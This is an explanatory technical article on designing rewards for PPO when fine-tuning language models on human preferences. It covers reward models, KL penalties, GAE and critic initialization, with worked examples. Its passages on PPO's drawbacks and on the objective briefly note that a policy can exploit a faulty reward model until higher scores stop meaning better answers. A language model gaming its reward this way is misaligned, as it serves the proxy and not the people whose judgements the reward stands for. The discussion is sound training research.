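# Reward design for Proximal Policy Optimization when language models are fine-tuned on human preferences

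## From human comparisons to a PPO update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its first training teaches it only to continue text from the internet. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, which comes next, people compare answers that the model has written, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model.

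Most of the early work used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where the environment supplies the reward. With human preferences there is no such environment, so developers have to build the reward themselves, mostly from a learned score and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

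*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already has the main parts of the method. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied them to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions, producing InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

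### What people compare, and what the reward model learns

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is often much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The number of responses people compare has varied. The 2019 experiments offered four, the summarization project offered pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but the pairs are highly correlated, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset. They prevented this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch element.

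The judgements are noisy. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the researchers on the summarization project agreed among themselves at about the same rate.

To turn such choices into a training signal, most RLHF work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers response $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) depends only on the gap between their qualities:

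$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With no gap the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73% and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. The reward model is a network, with parameters $\phi$, that computes $r$. Training looks for the parameters under which the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

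where the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the preferred response already leads by 3, the pair costs 0.05 and hardly moves the parameters; if it trails by 3, the cost is 3.05 and the pull is strong.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. Pairwise data can therefore determine differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu and colleagues explain. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. If a poem and an answer to a question about tax law both score 2, they may not be equally good.

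The reward model gives the whole response one number, mainly because the labels only compare whole responses. Someone who prefers one summary to another doesn't mark the clause that decided it. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, often the fine-tuned one, and replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a linear layer that has a single output. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program reads this output, the response's *score*, at the last token, after the network has processed the entire text.

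The score predicts people's choices about as well as people predict each other's. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

### Four models and one training step

The reinforcement learning stage in its simplest form needs two models, one to write responses and one to score them. Lambert counts four for PPO in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

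| Model | Usual starting point | What it computes | Does it change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The fine-tuned model | A probability for each possible next token | Yes |
| Reference model | A copy of the fine-tuned model | The same probabilities, before any reinforcement learning | No |
| Reward model | The fine-tuned model with a one-number output, after training on comparisons | A score for the whole response | No |
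| Critic | The reward model | At each token, a prediction of the total reward still to come | Yes |

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that picks actions, which here are tokens. Many papers call the critic the *value function*. In the summarization project, the critic shared no parameters with the policy, because updates to a shared network could have damaged the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy. This saved computation, and larger reward models could be unstable to train, which made them a worse starting point for the critic.

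A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes a response to each, and the program stores the probability of every token. The reward model scores each finished response. The reference model, meanwhile, runs over the same text and computes the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens. Comparing the two sets of probabilities gives the log-ratio of the response:

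$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The log-ratio is zero when both make the response equally likely, and positive when training has made it more likely. Its average over responses that the policy generates is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the policy from the reference model, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For 200-token responses, a divergence of 10 nats means that the policy typically gives each token it generates about 5% more probability than the reference model would.

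The program then combines the score and the log-ratio into a reward. Using generalized advantage estimation (GAE), it compares the reward with the critic's predictions to compute each token's *advantage*, which is how much better the token turned out than the critic predicted. The program updates the policy and the critic with a few gradient steps, commonly one to four according to Lambert. It then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one.

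### The clipped objective and the critic

The plainest way to use an advantage is to raise the log-probability of each token in proportion to it. Strictly, this is valid for one gradient step only, because after that step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. But sampling responses is expensive, so developers want several steps out of each batch. Schulman and colleagues noted that repeating the plain update on the same data often changes the policy by a destructive amount. PPO maximizes this instead:

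$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, which the update changes.
- $t$ is a position in the response, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all positions in the batch.
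- $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before position $t$, and $a_t$ is the token the policy wrote there.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ therefore starts at 1, and reaches 1.1 once the token has become 10% more likely.
- $A_t$ is the advantage.
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far the ratio may usefully move. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearer end of the range.

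If a token had probability 0.30 when the policy generated it and its advantage is positive, the update raises that probability. Above 0.36 the objective is flat, so the token contributes no further push. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability, and the token stops contributing below 0.24. The minimum matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because of updates meant for other tokens. For example, a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.20 is also outside the range, but the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so the update still pushes the probability up.

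Schulman and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the policy update on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while leaving the update unrestricted averaged −0.39. No version that used a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged above 0.74.

That KL penalty is easy to confuse with the one in RLHF, especially because both have a coefficient called β. Schulman and colleagues penalized distance from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which changes after every batch, whereas RLHF penalizes distance from a fixed reference model. Clipping likewise restrains how much a single batch can change the policy, but these changes can still add up to a very large one over a thousand batches. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) says that clipping prevents large deviations from the reference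 distribution. That seems wrong, or at least loose, because the clipped objective doesn't contain the reference model.

The critic learns at the same time, by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. It has the reward model's architecture, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, but its one-number output applies at any token of the response, not just the last. Since developers traditionally put the KL penalty into the reward, the critic learns to predict the reward minus that penalty. Suppose a response ends with a score of 1.2, and the critic predicted 0.5 at the start of the second sentence and 1.0 at its end. Ignoring the penalty, that sentence as a whole gets credit for the rise, although the reward model never scored it separately. Lambert also explains that subtracting a baseline like this, which depends only on the text so far, makes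 the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

### The objective and what it leaves open

Clipping and the critic are means. What they serve is the standard RLHF objective, the expected score minus β times the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

For a single response, the reward is the score minus β times the log-ratio. With β at 0.05, the usual setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a response with a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 10 nats gets a reward of 1.5. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

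The formula leaves many choices to developers. It gives one total per response, but PPO uses a reward at every token, so developers have to choose where in the response to assign each part. They could also use a finer-grained score, with one for each segment or even each token. They also have to choose β, which has no obvious value. The KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could write, which is infeasible to compute, so the program estimates it from the responses it has. Developers can choose among several estimators and include the estimate in the reward or directly in the loss.

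The score $r$ has an arbitrary zero point, its spread differs from one reward model to the next, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't bound it, so a few extreme scores can dominate a batch. Developers who care about length or safety often add further terms to the reward, and they have to weight each one against $r$. After PPO lowered their models' results on some public language benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues added a bonus, outside the reward, for predicting ordinary pretraining text well. Because $r$ only approximates human judgement, at some point in training a higher score stops meaning a better answer, so developers also have to decide when to stop training.

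### PPO's place in 2025 and 2026

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO with a critic as the approach that had dominated, and finds that recent work favours methods without a critic. Liu and colleagues still count PPO as an important baseline in open-source pipelines, but they list three drawbacks. The policy can exploit a faulty reward model, tuning the KL term can materially change the final model, and the constant sampling and value estimation take a lot of compute. In the summarization project, reinforcement learning for one 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

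Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It pursues the same objective, as Lambert stresses, and starts from the fact that the best policy under the KL penalty has a known form. From that form one can write a response's reward as β times its log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and what remains is a loss that applies directly to the human comparisons:

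$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

DPO training doesn't require generating new text from the policy, which saves a great deal of computation. In the original experiments, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%, as judged by GPT-4, but *Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the models had at most six billion parameters. Liu and colleagues don't conclude that either method is better overall. On their reading of the theory, an explicit reward model can help when data are scarce or the assumed model of preferences is wrong, and DPO is most attractive when the policy network can represent the preferences well.

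Critic-free methods keep the sampling and the score, but get their baseline from other responses to the same prompt. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. These methods drop the critic because it takes substantial memory and computation and because errors in its predictions can destabilize training, according to *PS-PPO* (2026). The saving is limited because generating responses takes most of the computation in every method that samples as it trains, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), and GRPO usually needs more responses per prompt than PPO does.

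GRPO has become a standard baseline even for training against a learned score. For example, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a replacement for ratio clipping on two preference datasets and compared it with GRPO rather than PPO with a critic. There is still no single established successor to PPO, though, and *Follow the Winners* (2026) calls the field fragmented.

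Some choices about the reward matter less, or disappear, under these other methods. Adding 10 to all four scores in the example above, or doubling them, doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so developers gain nothing there from a fixed shift or scaling of the score. DPO has no separate score to shift or scale. Standard GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so developers who want to reward individual reasoning steps need a version of the formula that sums the normalized rewards of the steps still to come. PPO's critic handles rewards at any token without modification.

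## What PPO receives at each token

A response's total reward is its score minus β times the log-ratio. The usual way to divide this total among the tokens comes from the code that OpenAI released with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The code subtracts a KL penalty at each token, equal to β times the log of the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's, and adds the whole score at the last token.

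### The reward sequence

This division loses nothing. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio of the response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If the response has $T$ tokens, the reward at position $t$ is

$$r_t=-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{if } t<T\end{cases}$$

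Here $\pi$ is the policy that generated the batch, and $r(x,y)$ is the response's score after any centring or scaling. The rewards $r_1$ to $r_T$ sum to the total.

PPO receives a penalty for each token that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and a small bonus for each token that it makes less likely. The bonuses can't outweigh the penalties in the long run, because the log-ratio at any position, averaged over the tokens the policy might write there, is at least zero.

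Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a blog post that works through OpenAI's 2019 code, gives an example with real numbers in which the prompt is "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". After one update the log-ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. With a score of 0.4 and β at 0.15, the starting value in that code, the rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. (The post leaves out the minus sign in front of β; without it, the penalty would become a bonus for drifting.) In the first batch the policy is still identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the score is the only reward.

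The log-ratios are only meaningful if the program computes both probabilities under the conditions in which the policy wrote the text. Developers therefore switch off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network. With dropout on, the same token would get a different probability at each pass, making the penalty unreliable. Before computing probabilities, the 2019 code also divides the network's outputs by the sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. When Hugging Face left this step out in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

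The discount factor γ also matters here. It multiplies a reward once for every step the reward lies in the future. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* sets γ to 1, as most RLHF work does. If γ were 0.99, a score 100 tokens away would count for 37% of its value. The policy could then gain in ways the labellers did not ask for, by finishing a good response sooner or delaying the end of a bad one.

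### From rewards to advantages

$V(s_t)$ stands for the critic's prediction just before the policy writes token $t$. GAE first computes how much each token changed the outlook, a quantity known as the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Nothing can follow the end token, so the prediction after it is zero. The advantage of a token is its own error plus a weighted sum of all the later ones:

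$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

In practice the program works backwards. The advantage of the last token is $\delta_T$, and each earlier one follows from $A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$.

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the two extremes in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. With λ at 0, a token's advantage is its own temporal-difference error. This keeps the noise low, but any mistake in the critic's next prediction directly affects the update. With λ at 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the rewards that followed minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because it depends on every token the policy sampled afterwards. The summarization project used 0.95, which is also the default in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*.

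The example response has five tokens, including the end token, and a score of 1.8. β is 0.05 and γ is 1. The table shows the advantages for λ = 0.95, with λ = 0 and λ = 1 for comparison.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Critic's prediction | $\delta_t$ (advantage if λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.020 | 1.0 | 0.080 | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 1.1 | 0.105 | 0.596 | 0.650 |
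| 3 | 0.9 | −0.045 | 1.2 | 0.155 | 0.516 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.200 | 0.381 | 0.390 |
| 5 (end) | 0.2 | 1.790 | 1.6 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

The rewards add up to 1.73, which is 1.8 minus 0.05 times the total log-ratio of 1.4. The critic predicted 1.0 at the first token, so the response did better than predicted, and every token gets a positive advantage. The third token has the largest log-ratio and gets the largest penalty, 0.045, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.2 after that token, which more than offsets the penalty. With λ = 0.95, the end token has the smallest advantage even though it receives nearly all the reward, because the critic already predicted 1.6 by then.

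Most programs shift and rescale the advantages across the batch before the update, which can make a small positive advantage negative. The critic's training target at each token is the advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction. At the first token, this target is 1.646. With λ at 1, it would be 1.73, the reward that actually followed.

Suppose instead that the critic has learned nothing and predicts 1.0 at every token. The advantages become 0.588, 0.640, 0.668, 0.751 and 0.790. The order has reversed, and the tokens nearest the end now get the most credit merely for being there. With such a critic all the temporal-difference errors before the last are just KL terms, so the score can reach an earlier token only through the weights in the GAE sum. With γ at 1, a token $k$ steps before the end gets it with weight $\lambda^k$:

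| Steps before the end | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with λ = 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.0000002 |
| Weight with λ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

A token's own KL term always enters its advantage at full weight. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, a score of 1.8 adds about 0.011 to the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier, while a log-ratio of 0.4 at that token subtracts 0.02. Early in a long response, the penalty can therefore be larger than the contribution from the score, and the update then mostly pulls the policy back towards the reference model. A good critic prevents this because its predictions change at the tokens that affect the score, often long before the end.

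### Why only the end token has a valid score

The best detailed public record of these numbers comes from a reproduction of the summarization project. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the project from scratch and published their code, models and training logs. They trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage of training.

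Supervised fine-tuning took one pass through 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and the reward model took one pass through 92,858 comparisons. PPO then generated a million summaries, using each post about 8.6 times. It worked in batches of 512 and made four passes over each batch. β was 0.05, γ was 1 and λ was 0.95, as in the original. GPT-3.5, instead of the human judges OpenAI had used, compared the trained models' summaries with the human-written ones. It chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time.

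A reward model computes a number at every token, although developers use only the last. Huang and colleagues printed these numbers for a summary that begins "Been with GF" and ends "leave me alone?". Some of them are:

| Token | Output |
|---|---|
| "Be" (the first token) | −4.87 |
| "with" | −5.85 |
| "for" | −7.04 |
| "me" | −3.93 |
| "alone" | −1.83 |
| Question mark | 0.24 |
| End token | 0.65 |

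The summary's score is 0.65. The Bradley–Terry loss compares outputs only at the end token, so training doesn't teach the network what to output at any other token. The −7.04 at "for" therefore doesn't measure the quality of that word. Outputs before the end token were almost always negative, regardless of which policy wrote the summary or which reward model scored it. Developers who want a meaningful reward within the response need another method.

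The program therefore has to find the end token, whose position varies because responses in a batch differ in length. It fills the shorter responses with padding tokens, then looks for the first padding token and steps back one place. Huang and colleagues advise against the common shortcut of using the end token itself as padding, because supervised fine-tuning ignores padding. The model would then get no training on the end token and would often fail to stop.

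### Responses that never stop

If the policy reaches the length limit without writing an end token, there is no valid score. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a fixed score in such cases. When the policy continued a passage of fiction with 24 tokens, the program looked for a full stop from the 16th token on and cut the text there. Continuations with no full stop in that range got −1, regardless of the reward model's score. For summaries, the program looked for a line break between tokens 55 and 75 and gave the same fixed score if there was none.

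Huang and colleagues adapted the rule to end tokens. Their policy always generates 53 tokens, and the program replaces everything after the first end token with padding before passing the result to the reward model. A response with no end token gets −1. The researchers suspect that the 2020 project did the same, because the model OpenAI released always finished its summaries within the limit, but the project's paper doesn't mention such a rule. The fixed score also discourages long answers, since a summary that overruns the limit gets −1 regardless of its content.

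GAE passes the fixed score back to earlier tokens as it would any other score. Suppose the limit had cut off the five-token response above after its fourth token. The reward there would be −1 and the response would end, so the fourth token's temporal-difference error would be −1 − 1.4 = −2.4. The advantages of the four tokens would be about −1.74, −1.91, −2.13 and −2.40, and the update would make all of them less likely, including any that did not contribute to the overrun.

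In other areas of reinforcement learning, programs that stop an episode early often substitute the critic's prediction for the missing future rewards, a convention Shen and colleagues describe. In this example, the fourth token's error would then be 0 + 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, as if the response had finished normally. That makes sense if the cut-off is an accident of data collection. But a user who gets half an answer is worse off, so a penalty fits better here.

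How harsh −1 is depends on the scale of the scores. OpenAI rescaled the 2019 scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses, so −1 was one standard deviation below the average. Huang and colleagues followed the 2020 project, which only shifted the scores until the human-written summaries averaged 0. The results could be very different. For one post in their paper, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave these scores:

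| Summary written by | Score |
|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter model after PPO | 2.87 |
| A person | −1.66 |
| 1-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning | −3.42 |
| 1-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning | −6.72 |

On this scale, a policy fresh from supervised fine-tuning would score higher by running past the limit (−1) than by finishing its summary (−3.42). A second post shows the same pattern, with −3.99 for the finished summary. This doesn't seem to have caused trouble, since Huang and colleagues report that their trained models always learned to stop. The supervised model could already do so, and once PPO has raised typical scores above zero, −1 works as a penalty. Still, anyone who reuses −1 should compare it with the scores of ordinary responses at the start of training.

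Hugging Face's trainer has an option that avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of an unfinished response instead of replacing the score. Adding 5 to every score then doesn't change the incentive to stop, while under the replacement rule it would greatly increase the penalty for overrunning. However, the score being reduced was never valid. If the limit had cut the summary that begins "Been with GF" just after "alone", a penalty of 1 would have made the total −2.83. One token later, after the question mark, the total would have been −0.76. The option is off by default, although the documentation recommends it.

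### Where the critic starts

In OpenAI's 2019 code, the critic was an extra output on the policy network. Its weights started at zero, so at first it predicted zero for every token, which is the uninformative case above. This was tolerable because responses were short. With λ at 0.95, the first token of a 24-token continuation still gets 31% of the score directly.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a separate network for the critic and initialized it as a copy of the reward model. In its comparison, PPO reached a clearly higher reward with separate policy and critic networks than with a shared one, but used more memory. Huang and colleagues also initialized the critic from the reward model, citing earlier research in which doing so improved the first updates and reduced the policy's drift.

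But the copy also inherits the reward model's outputs on unfinished responses, which the reward model was never trained to score. For the summary with a score of 0.65, a critic copied from that reward model predicts −4.87 after the first token and 0.24 just before the end token. With no KL terms yet and λ at 1, the second token's advantage is 0.65 + 4.87 = 5.52, and the end token's is 0.41. The second token's advantage is large because the reward model's output is low on an unfinished sentence, and it has little to do with what the policy wrote there. Most early tokens in most responses would get a similar boost.

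Training corrects this, because the critic's targets contain the rewards that followed. In a log that Huang and colleagues show from later in training, the reward is 4.50 at the end token and only a small KL term at each token before it. By then, the critic's predictions at the earlier tokens have become estimates of the final total, so the critic works much like a reward model for single tokens. The amount of damage the bad start does before then seems to depend on response length.

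### Long responses

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. A program checked the final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The training used no human preferences and no KL penalty.

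With PPO's usual settings, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy dropped. The reward came from a program that checks only the final answer and so does not favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they tended to be higher for earlier tokens. They blamed the critic, which had started as a copy of a reward model, and the λ of 0.95, which makes the critic's targets depend on its own faulty predictions and lets almost none of the final reward reach the early tokens.

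They made two changes:

- **Critic pre-training.** Before PPO begins, the policy stays frozen and writes responses, and the critic learns to predict the rewards that those responses actually receive.
- **Separate values of λ.** The critic's targets use λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token undiminished. The policy's advantages keep a lower λ, which reduces noise.

Accuracy on the AIME rose from 5.6% with plain PPO to 41.9% with both changes, and after critic pre-training the responses no longer collapsed in length. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was about the same when the policy's λ was 0.95 (41.3%) or 0.99 (41.9%), lower at 0.9 (34.3%) and lowest at 1 (29.4%). More critic pre-training wasn't always better. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

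Yuan and colleagues also argue that using a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias to the policy update. That is true of the prediction $V(s_t)$ that GAE subtracts, but not in general when the policy's λ is below 1, because the advantage then also includes the critic's later predictions and their errors. Using separate values of λ works because it makes the critic more accurate, and the policy update still depends on that accuracy.

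*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, measured what each change contributed. It again used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and AIME problems, with a program to check the answers. Plain PPO scored 5, and the full method, which includes several other changes to PPO, scored 60. The full method's score fell to 11 without critic pre-training and to 33 without separate values of λ.

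*VAPO* also replaces the policy's fixed λ with one that depends on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives a λ of 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Going back to a fixed λ lowered the score from 60 to 45. The formula makes the GAE weights add up to about 5% of the response's length, so even at 10,000 tokens the final reward has a direct weight of only about two in a billion at the first token. The advantage estimates for early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic, which is consistent with the large effect of pre-training it. The formula also doesn't suit short responses, since λ would fall to 0.6 for a 50-token summary and to zero at 20 tokens.

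A simpler remedy is to set λ to 1 for both the policy and the critic. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another project that trained on answers checked by rules, did this with otherwise plain PPO and no KL penalty. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) reports that accuracy and response length both improved significantly. PPO can therefore work with long responses, although the 29.4% that Yuan and colleagues got with λ at 1 suggests that the extra noise hurts performance.

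The same arithmetic applies to training on human preferences, since $\lambda^k$ doesn't depend on where the score comes from. At 53 tokens the first token still gets 7% of the score directly, so the standard settings may be adequate for Reddit summaries even while the critic is poor. In an answer of 300 tokens, a common length for chatbots, the first token gets almost none of it directly. The size of the effect may well differ from that in the mathematics experiments of Yuan and colleagues, however. A reward model gives graded scores to good and bad answers alike, and the KL penalty, which those experiments didn't use, resists sudden changes in length.

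There is little direct evidence from preference training. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers retrained the reward model during PPO and reset the critic each time. Running more PPO updates before each retraining gave a higher final reward, and a higher reward at the same KL divergence. The researchers suspect that the critic's inaccuracy early in training, which they plot, explains this result. Developers can easily check their own runs by plotting the advantages of the first few batches against token position, as Yuan and colleagues did. If the advantages fall steadily from the first token to the last, the critic probably needs to be trained before the policy.

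## What the KL penalty does and how strong to make it

The KL penalty is the only reward at every token before the last, but it is usually small compared with the reward model's score. A response with a log-ratio of 10 nats loses 0.5 points if β is 0.05 and 0.2 points if β is 0.02. By comparison, Huang and colleagues' scores for four summaries of one Reddit post spanned almost 10 points. Published values of β range from 0.001 to 0.1, and researchers disagree about how much the penalty matters.

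### What the penalty is for

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives the KL penalty a third purpose, besides keeping responses varied (as an "entropy bonus") and keeping them where the reward model is valid. In the story-continuation experiments, the penalty was part of the task. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

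The first and third purposes are visible in the algebra. For any prompt,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The other term is high when the policy writes responses that are likely under the reference model. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets the two terms as a bonus for variety and a bonus for fluency. Both are needed, because the variety bonus alone would favour random tokens and the fluency bonus alone would favour the reference model's few most probable responses.

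*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) says the penalty also serves to preserve what the reference model already knows, but the evidence for this is weak. Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models without the pretraining bonus, using a range of values for β and measuring drift from the original GPT-3. Even at β = 2, a hundred times their usual setting, performance on the reading benchmarks DROP and SQuAD did not fully recover, and the score on validation prompts dropped significantly. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it does little to constrain the policy on other text. The pretraining bonus acts directly on ordinary text, and a large enough bonus did restore performance on both benchmarks.

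### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what a given β would lead to if training ran to the end. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

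A Lagrange multiplier η enforces the constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each response's probability is zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\eta=0$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating then gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

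The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximizing the objective means minimizing the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Korbak describes this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

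$Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which scores 1 point higher. The optimal odds in its favour are $e^{1/\beta}$:

| β | Optimal odds for a gap of 1 point |
|---|---|
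| 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 |

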